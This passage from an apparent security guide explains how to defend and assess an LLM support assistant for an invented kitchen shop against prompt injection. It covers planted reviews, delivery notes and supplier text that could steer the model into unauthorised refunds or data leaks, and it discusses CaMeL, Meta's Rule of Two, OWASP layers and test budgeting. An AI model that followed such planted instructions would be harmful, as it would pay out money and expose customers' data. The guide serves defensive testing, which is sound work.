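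The shop's approval screen should therefore show the order record, the amount and the customer's own words, since an injection may have shaped the model's summary. Asking staff for approval less often should help too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Code showed 84% fewer approval prompts when it automatically approved actions inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits damage. Similarly, the shop could rely on its fixed limits for refunds under £20 and send only larger ones to staff. Reviewing 40 of those a day at half a minute each would take an employee 20 minutes.

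Many commercial products haven't taken this approach. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes agents that still depend on user approval, often with an LLM reviewer as the only alternative. An assessor who finds an approval button should still check what the application would allow if the user approved every request.

### Logging

Logging may help the shop prevent further bad refunds, though it can't stop the first. David C suggests recording the model's full input and output, along with its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed calls may be the first sign of one. The shop should also record the source of each passage in the context and every request its own code refused.

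Someone has to notice when defences are being triggered repeatedly, and *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) proposes two alerts for this. One fires when a single session triggers several defences within a few turns, and the other when the share of sessions that trigger any defence rises unusually. A planted review that works the first time would set off neither alert, although the shop might still notice a jump in refunds.

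Full logs contain home addresses, receipts and private complaints, so the shop has to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them. If employees use an LLM to search the logs, any hostile text in them will also reach a second model.

### Dropping privileges when the model reads

David C also quotes a rule from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company wouldn't let a stranger use its internal tools, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to use them either.

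In the shop, a reviewer has no right to see other people's orders or approve refunds, so under this rule the assistant should lose both abilities as soon as a review enters its context. It shouldn't get them back until the application starts a fresh context without the review. The same applies to delivery notes, since couriers can write in that field but can't approve refunds.

The easiest fix is often to keep untrusted text away from the model. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of a booking assistant, the model can see when the user is free but can't read the descriptions of calendar events, where someone might have planted an instruction. The shop's look-up could also return the product, price and delivery date without the courier's notes. The assistant then couldn't answer questions about the notes, but the customer could read them on her order page.

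Taking away tools doesn't remove private data already in the context. If the assistant looks up an address and then reads a hostile review, it may still put the address into its answer, so the shop also needs the limits on images and links.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

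- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state (make a lasting change, such as a payment) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't run without supervision, such as human approval. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but adds state changes, so it also covers an unauthorised refund that leaks no data.

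The shop's assistant has all three properties. Removing A isn't realistic, because anyone with an account can type into the chat. Meta's example of a public travel assistant has the same problem. That assistant keeps A and B, and a person must confirm every booking or payment. The shop could require the same confirmation for refunds. It could also split the work between sessions, so that the session that reads reviews can't access orders.

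Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the Rule of Two the best practical advice then available, but soon found a flaw in Meta's diagram, which marked the combination of A and C as "safe". Posting on Hacker News as simonw, he objected that untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. For example, an assistant that read the shop's reviews and published answers on product pages would satisfy the rule, but a planted review could still make it tell every visitor that a cracked kettle is safe. Meta's team accepted the criticism and changed the diagram.

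Meta's list of limits includes false information in an agent's answers and users who confirm a warning without thinking. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) adds that a similar three-part scheme works only if developers label every tool and data source correctly, and that a source they once trusted can later become a route for an attack. The shop's help pages became such a route when an employee copied in the supplier's guide.

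It is also unclear whether saving a note for the customer's next chat counts as changing state. It probably should, because an instruction in the note would carry over into a session that otherwise looks clean.

The Rule of Two is most useful at the start of an assessment, because it takes a few minutes and shows which assistants need a closer look. An assistant could still be dangerous even if it passes, and a failure may be acceptable if code tightly limits the assistant's third property.

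### Separating reading from acting

A more ambitious approach lets an application read untrusted text and take actions, but never gives both jobs to the same model. In 2023, Willison proposed a version called the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no access to tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output only by name, so it can tell the application to display "summary 1", for example, without seeing the summary itself.

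*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) identifies a gap in this design. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the address. If someone has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the planted text.

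Their system, CaMeL, closes that gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder:

1. The privileged model reads only her request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program to fetch the email, extract an address and send the reminder there.
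2. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it reaches the extraction step, it gives the email to the quarantined model, which returns an address.
3. The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to each value. They record where it came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy that the recipient must be trusted. If Bob's address is on the user's list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask her to approve it.

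The guarantee covers which actions can happen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines it as control-flow integrity, which means that the sequence of tool calls has to follow a plan made only from trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one. The policies then restrict what data each call may carry, but neither they nor control-flow integrity ensures that a summary is true.

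CaMeL also assumes that the user is trustworthy, since the user's request determines the plan. That is reasonable for a personal email assistant. In the shop, it would protect customers from hostile reviewers, but the shop would still be exposed to hostile customers, so the refund tool would need the same limits as before. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, writes that he has trouble thinking such policies through and worries about asking ordinary users to do it.

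The other drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. Because the privileged model plans before it sees any data, it can't easily revise the plan when a result is unexpected. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which one agent delegates to four others. Applying CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of 112 tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may shrink as models improve.

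They also found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents pass text to one another. In their example, one agent reads a database and a second sends messages. A coordinating agent includes text from the database in its instructions to the second agent, which trusts everything in those instructions. On another benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. All the remaining successes came from text passed between agents. When the researchers sent instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded.

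If staff software used an LLM to sort the kitchen shop's ticket summaries, the summaries would cross the same kind of boundary, and applying CaMeL only to the assistant wouldn't protect that second model.

### Choosing a pattern for the shop

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, including the dual LLM and a general form of CaMeL. All of them sacrifice some flexibility to limit the effect of hostile text.

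| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list, if the text is in the user's message |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what a planned call contains, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a tightly limited answer, then code or another model combines the answers | Falsify the answer for its own document |
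| Dual LLM | One model calls tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text | Falsify the values that the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that processes the untrusted data, as in CaMeL | Alter the data in the program's planned steps, unless a policy blocks it |
| Context-minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes the reply | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

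The action-selector is probably the best choice for the shop's orders and refunds, because customers want only a few things done and mistakes cost money. If a customer wrote that her kettle had arrived cracked, the model would choose "report damage" from the list. The application would then ask her to pick one of her recent orders and upload a photograph for staff. Code would apply the refund limits and display a standard reply. The order record would never enter the model's context, so an instruction in the delivery notes would have no effect. If the customer attacked the model directly, she could at most get it to choose a different item from the list, and the application would still check that she was allowed to take that action.

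The assistant would become less pleasant to talk to, because it couldn't discuss the details of an order and would have to pass unusual requests to an employee. For general questions, the shop could keep a separate help assistant that reads only staff-written pages and has no tools.

Reviews don't fit into either part. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that their furniture retailer's chatbot doesn't retrieve reviews, and the kitchen shop could do the same. If customers value review summaries, map-reduce would be safer than the present search. A separate model call for each review would tick fixed categories such as "easy to clean" or "arrived damaged", and code would count the ticks. A hostile reviewer could then misrepresent their own experience, as they already can with an ordinary false review.

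This works only if the conversion is strict. If the model could add a free-text comment, an instruction might pass through it. Red Hat notes that a related design, which turns untrusted text into limited types of data, can make agents less successful because it removes useful context. Developers also have to build it separately for each application.

### Three layers without an enforced boundary

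A June 2026 study by Ahmed and colleagues shows why an assessor should look closely at anything a supplier calls "privilege control". They tested three layers of defence on a customer-support chatbot with 500 product documents, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The first layer checks the user's message against known attack patterns and runs a trained classifier on it. The second labels each part of the context by source, tells the model which sources take priority, and scans retrieved passages for known attacks. The third checks the answer for leaked instructions, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's role.

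The second layer is called "privilege-constrained", but its ranking of sources works only if the model follows the labels, because nothing in the application enforces it. All three layers therefore belong with the filters, and the results show how well a combination of filters can work. The test used 284 attacks and 224 harmless queries, and the table gives averages across the three models.

| Layers in use | Attack success rate | Harmless queries blocked or altered |
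|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| 1: input screening | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| 2: source labels and scanning | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| 3: output checks | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| 1 and 2 | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| 1 and 3 | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| 2 and 3 | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

Each layer helped, and together they added a median delay of only 61.2 milliseconds. Output checks were the most effective single layer, perhaps because they can catch the result of an attack regardless of its entry point.

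The layers' combined reduction was 60.1 percentage points, less than the 79.6-point sum of their individual reductions. This means the layers overlap, as one would expect, although Ahmed and colleagues write that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects. It is also odd that all three layers together interfered with fewer harmless queries than layers 2 and 3 did without layer 1. The researchers write that the second layer leaves fewer injections for the third to examine, but this does not explain the result, because harmless queries contain no injections.

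The attacks were also fixed in advance and each took a single turn, so the 11.3% figure is weak evidence about an attacker who adapts. Of the 32 attacks that got through, the researchers attributed 12 to unfamiliar wording and eight to retrieved passages that implied an instruction without stating it. The models are old, too, and a current one might resist more of the attacks by itself.

The chatbot in the study had no tools, so a successful attack produced only a bad answer. If the shop put the same three layers around its refund assistant, roughly one in nine of these attacks would still succeed, and the payment code would have to reject the resulting refund requests.

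## Setting the scope of an assessment

The shop's developers may be confident that their payment code would reject a refund request prompted by an attacker. An assessment can check this only if its scope includes the payment code. If the owner asks someone to "test the chatbot", the assessor could spend two weeks typing into the chat window and report that the assistant refused nearly every trick, without writing in the delivery-notes field or calling the refund function.

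A scope is a written agreement about what the assessor will and won't test, and under what conditions. The main decisions are the harms to rule out, the system boundary, the attacker's access, the user roles, the environment, the exclusions and the conditions for stopping. It is sensible to make them in that order because later decisions depend on earlier ones.

### The harms to rule out

It is better to start from the few losses that would seriously hurt the shop than from a list of attacks, because attackers can always invent another one. A diagram in OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks supports this approach. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an article on a Taiwanese site for IT workers, describes it as a set of rings, with the attacker's ways in on the outside, the weaknesses that make an attack worse in the middle, and the resulting harms at the centre. Attacks move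 inwards through the rings, and defenders plan in the opposite direction, starting from the harms. Eric concludes that there's no standard answer to which of the ten risks a company should fix first, because that depends on which harm it is least able to withstand.

Suppose the shop's owner most needs to rule out these:

1. The shop pays a refund that its own rules don't allow.
2. One customer's orders, address or saved notes reach someone else.
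3. A ticket misleads an employee into giving a customer something, or runs code in the employee's browser.

An assessor could tell whether any of these had happened, but not whether a goal like "the assistant must be secure" had been met. Choosing these outcomes also settles what the assessor can ignore. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of the free online guide AI Exchange, advises testers to remove attacks whose success the owner would accept, but to keep them on file in case circumstances change. The shop's owner might accept a customer getting the assistant to answer in rhyme, while a car dealership, in OWASP's example, might not accept a chatbot quoting prices.

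### The boundary, the attacker and the roles

The harms determine the system boundary. To rule out unauthorised refunds, the assessor has to follow a request from each entry point through the model to the payment code, so the boundary includes all of these. The third harm also involves the ticket software, which may belong to another company. The shop can't give permission to attack that company's servers. If the supplier agrees, the assessor can check how a hostile ticket displays in the shop's own account. If the supplier refuses, the assessor can examine only the text that the assistant sends, and the scope should record that nobody tested the display.

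The next step is to decide who the attacker is and what they can already do. Anyone who opens a free account at the shop can chat, upload files, post reviews and fill in delivery notes. A third-party seller can write receipts, and a courier can add to the delivery notes. An employee who edits help pages could do more damage than any of them, though the owner may reasonably rely on other controls to deal with dishonest staff. But the supplier's kettle guide got into the help pages through an honest employee, so the scope should include hostile text from suppliers even if it excludes hostile employees.

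The scope also needs to state how much effort the attacker is expected to make. For a related kind of test, OWASP advises testers to keep searching for as long as the relevant attacker would be able and willing to. Someone seeking a £50 refund might give up after an evening, while someone who could get every customer's address might work for months. In either case, the assessor should be free to revise an attack after seeing the result.

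The assessor next records which roles users can take and who can reach each interface, as the practitioner's checklist *AI cybersecurity review and testing* (liodeus, 2024) recommends. At the shop, the roles are visitors who haven't logged in, customers, reviewers, sellers, support staff and managers. The assessor needs at least two customer accounts because the second harm involves two people. With one account, the assessor could confirm that the assistant shows a customer her own order, but not that it hides the order from everyone else.

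### Environment, exclusions and stopping

Most testing should take place on a copy of the site, because on the live site a real customer might ask about kettles while a planted review is still in the collection. If the application then saved a note from her chat, the note would remain after the testers deleted the review.

The copy has to behave like the live site, though. OWASP says to use the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, and to send attacks through the application so that its filters apply. A copy with 12 reviews would retrieve a planted one for almost any question, while the live site, with perhaps 40,000, might retrieve it only for a few. The copy should also have the same fallback arrangements, because a different model may answer many of the requests. In one of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, an older model answered most of them.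 The assessor can usually check for differences by comparing the two configurations, which is safer than attacking the live site to see whether it responds the same way.

Exclusions restrict the assessor but not an attacker, so each one needs a reason. The shop might exclude floods of traffic, which would disrupt its hosting company's other customers, and the courier's computers, which the shop has no right to let anyone test. OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings and says an untested route into a document collection is "not an assumption of safety". The final report should therefore repeat the exclusions where the owner will see them.

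The last of these decisions is when to stop. The assessor should stop if a test reaches a real person's data, money or inbox, which could happen if someone left the copy connected to the live email service. The assessor should also stop if the test reaches a spending limit, damages a service that people are using, or reveals signs that a real attacker has already found the same flaw. A successful attack isn't usually a reason to stop, since finding one is the purpose of the work. The agreement should name someone at the shop who can halt the test and someone who will answer the phone if the assessor halts it.

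Evidence of a real attack can also create legal duties. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*). The Act governs products, not how a business deploys an agent, so this duty is more likely to fall on the maker of a chatbot plugin than on a shop that installs it. The assessor should still know whom to tell about evidence of an attack.

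### Testing the application and testing the model

An assessor can test how often the model follows hostile text and what happens in the application when it does. Most of the assessor's time should go to the application, because the shop can fix it. The shop can't retrain the model, which it rents, and the provider may replace the model next month.

The two kinds of test also produce different kinds of evidence. OWASP recommends checking tool calls "independently of the LLM", by sending hand-made calls straight to the code that is supposed to reject them. At the shop, the assessor would log in as one customer and ask the payment code to refund another customer's order. If the code rejects the call because the order belongs to someone else, it should do so every time, whatever input the model has received. A test in which the model declines to make the call is weaker evidence, because the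 model may make it on the next attempt.

The same approach works for retrieval. The assessor can query the search collection directly from two accounts and compare the results. If one customer's search returns another's saved notes, OWASP counts the test as failed even if the model doesn't use them, because the search has already retrieved private text for the wrong customer.

Direct checks don't replace tests with the model in place. The payment code may accept a refund that is within the limit and on the right order, even though the customer never asked for it. Only a test of the whole path can show whether a delivery note leads the assistant to request such a refund.

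A conventional web penetration test, in which a tester looks for ordinary flaws in a site's code and configuration, has to be part of the assessment in any of these situations:

- The application puts the model's output into a web page, a database command or a request to another server.
- The model can call tools that hold more authority than the person using the chat.
- The feature accepts files, which other software has to open and read before the model sees any text.
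- Nobody has tested the login, session and access checks since the developers added the feature.

The shop's assistant meets the first three and possibly the fourth. The simpler help assistant, with its plain text and public pages, might need only a check of its display if the rest of the site recently passed a test.

Some of the worst flaws described so far were conventional. Lenovo's chatbot lacked output encoding, and the chatbot that revealed other people's orders lacked an ownership check. The plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied accepted the conversation history sent by the visitor's browser without verifying it. A tester who only typed messages would have missed this. OWASP recommends combining the two kinds of testing, and says that teams need people who understand search systems as well as people who can attack them, because many retrieval failures come from configuration rather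 than the model.

### What the assessor needs to know

Before starting, the assessor should ask the shop for these:

| Item | Why the assessor needs it |
|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram | To find every route into the context, including easily forgotten ones such as delivery notes |
| System prompt | To see which limits exist only as instructions to the model |
| Tool definitions | To learn what each tool accepts, such as whether the model chooses the amount of a refund |
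| Permissions | To learn what the database, payment and email accounts behind the tools can do |
| Model version | To tie the results to a particular model, and to any fallback |
| Filter settings | To compare results with the filters on and off |
| Test accounts | To act as two customers, a seller and a support employee |
| Logs | To see the full context, the tool calls and the requests that code refused |

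A developer can probably draw the diagram in an afternoon, and drawing it sometimes reveals a problem before testing starts. For example, if nobody at the shop knows whether the order look-up returns delivery notes, that is worth reporting.

Security testers disagree about how much of this information to accept. For attacks on the model itself, OWASP distinguishes perfect-knowledge tests, where the tester has the model's parameters (the numbers set during training), from zero-knowledge tests, where the tester sees only the model's output. The shop doesn't have its provider's parameters, so it is choosing how much the tester should know about the application.

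Withholding the documents makes the test more realistic, because a real attacker won't have them. It gives some idea of how quickly a stranger could find a flaw, and whether anyone at the shop would notice them looking. But assessors have much less time than attackers. Aim Security's team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot before it could demonstrate EchoLeak, and few shops would pay for three months. In a ten-day assessment without documents, a tester could easily spend half the time guessing how the assistant works and never think of the delivery notes.

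Testers also need the logs to tell what stopped an attack. If a tester asks for an improper refund and doesn't get one, the model may have declined, a filter may have blocked the message, or the payment code may have rejected the call. All three look the same in the chat window, but only the payment code's check would still protect the shop if the model and the filter failed.

Sharing the system prompt with testers doesn't make a test unrealistic. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's advice to design "under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". SC Media adds that hidden context shouldn't be the only control on who may do what. If a flaw is dangerous only to an application whose system prompt has been read, the application's security depends on text that probably won't stay secret.

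It's probably best for the shop's tester to work without the documents on the first day and with them after that, because a tester who has read the system prompt can't go back to guessing as an outsider would.

### Permission and personal data

In many countries, it's a crime to access a computer system without permission, and a tester's good intentions may not be a defence. The assessor therefore needs written authorisation before sending any test messages. It should name the testers, systems, accounts, dates and permitted methods. Someone entitled to give permission for those systems has to sign it. The shop's owner can sign for the shop's own application. The hosting company, the payment company and the supplier of the ticket software may each have their own conditions.

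The model provider will have conditions too, and the shop's permission doesn't override them. The assessor should read the provider's current usage policy and any published rules on security testing, ask in writing about anything unclear, and keep a dated copy of the answer. Attack messages can trigger the provider's automated misuse checks. If the provider then suspended an account that the live assistant also uses, the assistant would go offline for every customer. A separate test account avoids this, if the provider's rules allow one.

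The test database should contain invented customer records. Developers often build a test copy of a site from live data, and changing the names isn't enough if real addresses remain in delivery notes or old complaints. Any real data left in the copy could reach the model provider, the test logs and the assessor's laptop. The shop and the assessor should agree where to store the evidence, who can read it and when to delete it. If real data turns up, the assessor should record only enough to prove the problem and call the shop's contact.

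### Finding gaps with OWASP's layers

Even an assessor who knows the shop's assistant well can overlook part of it, so it helps to compare a draft scope with a list that someone else wrote. The *AI Exchange* is an OWASP flagship project and, by its own description, shaped ISO/IEC 27090, the international standard on AI security. It divides tests of retrieval systems into five layers and tests of agents into four. The shop's assistant uses retrieval and calls tools, so all nine layers are worth checking.

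| OWASP's layer | Counterpart in the shop | What the assessor could miss by using only the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: ingestion | Software that copies in help pages and reviews | A flaw in the program that opens documents |
| Retrieval: indexing | The searchable copy of those texts | Whether a deleted review stays in the copy |
| Retrieval: search | The code that picks passages | Whether one account can retrieve another's text |
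| Retrieval: prompt assembly | The code that labels passages and adds them to the context | Whether a review gets the same label as a help page |
| Retrieval: output | The chat window and emails | How the email program displays the text |
| Agent: reasoning | The model's choice of tool calls | Instructions that arrive by other entry points |
| Agent: tool execution | Checks in the look-up, refund and email code | Whether the checks work without the model |
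| Agent: infrastructure | Keys, server access and logs | Whether someone could steal a key or alter the logs |
| Agent: communication between agents | The ticket, if staff software uses an LLM to read it | The effect on that second model |

The indexing layer is the easiest to forget. If an employee deletes a hostile review from the product page but the search collection keeps its own copy, the assistant may go on reading the review for weeks while everyone believes it is gone. A tester who only adds text would miss this problem. OWASP recommends deleting or correcting a document and then confirming that the change reaches the search collection and any temporary copies.

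OWASP also has a separate AI Testing Guide, which lists 32 tests in four layers: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for infrastructure and five for data. OWASP classes the guide as an incubator project, so it is less established than the AI Exchange. The first two application tests cover direct and indirect prompt injection. Including them in this layer is helpful because people often describe prompt injection as purely a fault in the model.

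Most of the model tests concern things the shop can't control, such as poisoned training sets, so the shop can reasonably exclude those tests as long as the scope states the exclusion. Two other tests are more useful for finding gaps. One covers resource exhaustion, where someone uses up computing power or money. For example, a visitor could run up a large bill by using the assistant as a free programming tool. The owner's three harms don't include this risk, and the nine layers don't make it obvious. The owner can now add it or deliberately leave it out.

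The other test covers data minimisation and consent, including whether the order look-up needs to return a home address when a customer has asked only about a cracked kettle. Removing the address from the result would take less work than testing every way it might leak.

### The OWASP Top 10 for 2026

Clients often ask for a test "against the OWASP Top 10". The Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks kinds of risk and isn't a test plan, but it's a convenient way to check the scope because developers and managers are likely to recognise it. The 2025 ranks below come from the changes Invicti reports.

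| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | In the shop's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Yes, from all five entry points |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Yes, for customers' data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Yes, for all the tools |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | No |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Only text planted in reviews, help pages and records |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Only whether spending limits work |
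| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Only false statements that an attacker causes |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | The assessor treats the system prompt as known |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Yes, for access to the search collection |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Yes, in the chat window, emails and tickets |

"Vector and embedding weaknesses" are faults in search that represents text as lists of numbers to find passages with similar meanings. "Hidden context exposure" replaces the older category "system prompt leakage" and also covers tool descriptions and other text users aren't supposed to see.

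A scope that refers to the list should name the edition, because the numbers have changed. LLM05 meant improper output handling in 2025 and means data and model poisoning in 2026, so a developer given a finding labelled only "LLM05" could look up the wrong page. On 12 August 2026, Eric found that OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although the 2026 edition was available elsewhere on the site. OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for agentic applications and, according to Invicti, says that neither list covers everything alone. The shop's assistant calls tools and keeps notes between chats, so the assessor should consult both lists.

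Earlier editions of OWASP's ranking depended entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that they came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. OWASP's classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and the practitioners' vote for the rest, because the project's leaders didn't want a single noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. A quarter was still enough to move an entry when the incident data differed greatly from the vote.

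Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten if ranked on incidents alone. In its document, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP attributes the gap to what it calls a defence effect: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database."

That may be partly right, but the count alone isn't enough to show it. Attackers may not have tried often, or companies may not have noticed the attacks, since most of the chatbot plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined didn't show owners the retrieved text. Vulnerability databases also mainly list flaws in widely used products. If a customer tricked the kitchen shop's own assistant into paying a refund, the incident would probably never appear in one.

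Incidents are also difficult to classify. The public record of EchoLeak attributes the flaw to "Ai command injection" and lists its effect as information disclosure. A classifier could therefore file it by cause, under prompt injection, or by effect, under sensitive information disclosure. If OWASP's classifiers often went by effect, the data undercount prompt injection for a reason unrelated to defences.

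OWASP's data are not enough to support Invicti's claim that low incident counts "mean the defenses are working". A better test would compare well-defended applications with neglected ones. If the defences work, the neglected applications should show more injections, assuming their owners notice and report them.

The vote has weaknesses too. Constantin notes that Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, is also chief AI officer at a security company. His job alone doesn't discredit a vote by hundreds of people, but many of those who know enough to vote probably also earn their living addressing these risks. The ranking is a good reason to include prompt injection in the shop's assessment, but it doesn't estimate how likely the shop is to be attacked.

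### Choosing what to test most

The shop's assistant has five entry points and five effects, which makes 25 pairs. For each pair, the assessor asks whether the entry point can be used to cause the effect, such as whether text in a delivery note can cause a refund. A simple plan that tests all the pairs equally would put as much effort into whether a customer can alter her own chat window as into whether a stranger can empty the refund budget.

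Suppose instead that the assessor tests ten pairs in depth and the other fifteen lightly. Each of the ten gets 20 test cases, run ten times each, and each of the fifteen gets five cases, run five times each. The cases differ in wording or approach, and each is run several times because a model can respond differently to the same text. The numbers are illustrative, and no standard prescribes them.

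| Entry point | Text in the browser | Order look-up | Refund | Email | Staff ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | 5 × 5 | **20 × 10** | **20 × 10** | 5 × 5 | **20 × 10** |
| Uploaded file | 5 × 5 | 5 × 5 | **20 × 10** | 5 × 5 | 5 × 5 |
| Help pages and reviews | **20 × 10** | 5 × 5 | **20 × 10** | **20 × 10** | 5 × 5 |
| Order records with delivery notes | 5 × 5 | 5 × 5 | **20 × 10** | 5 × 5 | **20 × 10** |
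| Notes from earlier chats | 5 × 5 | 5 × 5 | **20 × 10** | 5 × 5 | 5 × 5 |

The ten pairs in bold need 10 × 20 × 10 = 2,000 runs, and the other fifteen need 15 × 5 × 5 = 375, for a total of 2,375.

The assessor tests all five refund pairs in full because unauthorised refunds are the owner's first concern, and money that has left the shop is hard to recover. An attack may also need different wording at each entry point, so the assessor couldn't infer much about attacks through receipts from success or failure through the chat.

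The chat and the order look-up are a deep pair because someone who types a request can read the answer. An attacker who plants a review needs another way to get stolen data out, so the deep pairs for reviews are the browser and the email. If a planted review causes a look-up but neither the browser nor the email can send the result to the attacker, the leak probably stops there. The browser pair would also cover a planted review that makes the assistant give dangerous advice about a cracked kettle.

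Two pairs involving tickets are tested in depth. In the first, the assistant's summary is based mostly on the customer's messages, and the employee who reads it can approve more than the assistant can. In the second, a false claim comes from a delivery note, and an employee may be more inclined to believe it because it came from the shop's own order record.

The other fifteen pairs are less urgent but still carry risk. A customer who plants text in her own receipt and sees a strange reply has mostly affected herself. An instruction in saved notes usually affects only one customer, as long as the application keeps customers' notes separate, which the assessor can check directly. Some of these choices are debatable. A shop that sold mainly through third-party sellers might test uploaded receipts more and delivery notes less.

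If a light test turns up something unexpected, such as an uploaded file that causes the application to email the wrong person even once, that pair should get the same testing as the ten in bold. This would take another 175 runs, so the scope should specify whether the assessor can add them without asking.

The table treats each attack as one route in and one effect, so it can miss attacks that unfold in stages. For example, a review might put a false statement into a customer's saved notes, which might then affect a ticket a month later. The assessor should use some of the cases in the deep pairs to test sequences like this and conversations of several turns. OWASP recommends testing single messages and longer conversations separately, because a model that resists attacks in single messages may fail in longer conversations.

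The run budget also makes simulated payments essential. The refund column alone has 1,000 runs, which would cost the shop £50,000 if each led to a real £50 refund.

Model charges should be much smaller, but they're harder to predict. If each run needed four model calls at 2p each, the 2,375 runs would cost £190. A run that went wrong could cost far more than the expected 8p. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can turn into "dozens or hundreds of operations", and he recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on tool calls, and timeouts. The assessor needs similar limits. A cap of £400 would leave room for repeats and extra pairs, and a maximum of 20 model calls per run would stop a loop from using up the money overnight.

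### A sample scope statement

For the kitchen shop, the agreement might read as follows. The details are as invented as the shop.

> From 11 to 22 January 2027, the assessor will test whether text from customers, reviewers, sellers, couriers or suppliers can make the support assistant pay a refund that the shop's rules forbid, disclose one customer's data to someone else, or harm the shop through a staff ticket. The tests will run on a copy of the site with invented customers and simulated payments, and with the live site's model version, system prompt, tools, permissions and filters. The shop will provide test accounts on the first day, and its documents and logs on the second. The assessor will test 25 pairs of entry points and effects in 2,375 runs, and may add up to 350 runs where a light test succeeds. The assessor will also test each tool and the search collection directly, and carry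 out a conventional penetration test of the chat window, file upload, tools and ticket display. Model charges must not exceed £400. The assessor will stop and phone the shop's named contact if a test reaches a real person's data, money or inbox, disrupts a live service, reaches the spending limit or uncovers signs of a real attack. The assessment does not cover the provider's servers or how it trained the model, the supply chain of the shop's software, the ticket supplier's servers, the courier's systems, dishonest employees, floods of traffic, attacks in languages other than English, wrong answers that no attacker caused, or any model, prompt or tool that the shop changes after testing begins.

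## Carrying out the tests

The assessor now has 25 pairs of entry points and effects to cover, 2,375 runs to use and a copy of the shop to attack. Before sending any hostile messages, the assessor checks that the payment simulator is connected. If it isn't, every attempt to get an improper refund will fail and the shop will look safe.

OWASP therefore advises testers to confirm that controls work under normal conditions before attacking them. At the shop, the assessor logs in as a customer whose kettle really arrived cracked and checks that she gets her £32, that the look-up finds her order and that a ticket reaches the test staff account. A few dozen ordinary questions will also show how often the filters block honest customers. The assessor should repeat these questions after every fix, because a filter could stop all the attacks by rejecting every complaint about a broken kettle.

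### Testing permissions without the model

The assessor then runs the direct checks required by the scope, which bypass the model. Logged in as customer A, the assessor sends manually written requests to the code behind each tool.

| Request from customer A | What the code should do |
|---|---|
| Look up customer B's order | Refuse |
| Refund customer B's order | Refuse |
| Refund £80 on A's own order | Refuse, or pass it to an employee |
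| Refund the same £32 order twice | Pay once |
| Email A's order history to an address that isn't on A's account | Refuse |
| Search for text that appears only in B's saved notes or uploaded receipt | Return nothing |

Each unauthorized request, such as user A looking up another customer's order, needs a matching authorized one, such as A looking up her own. If the code refuses both, the cause is probably a broken connection, not a working permission check.

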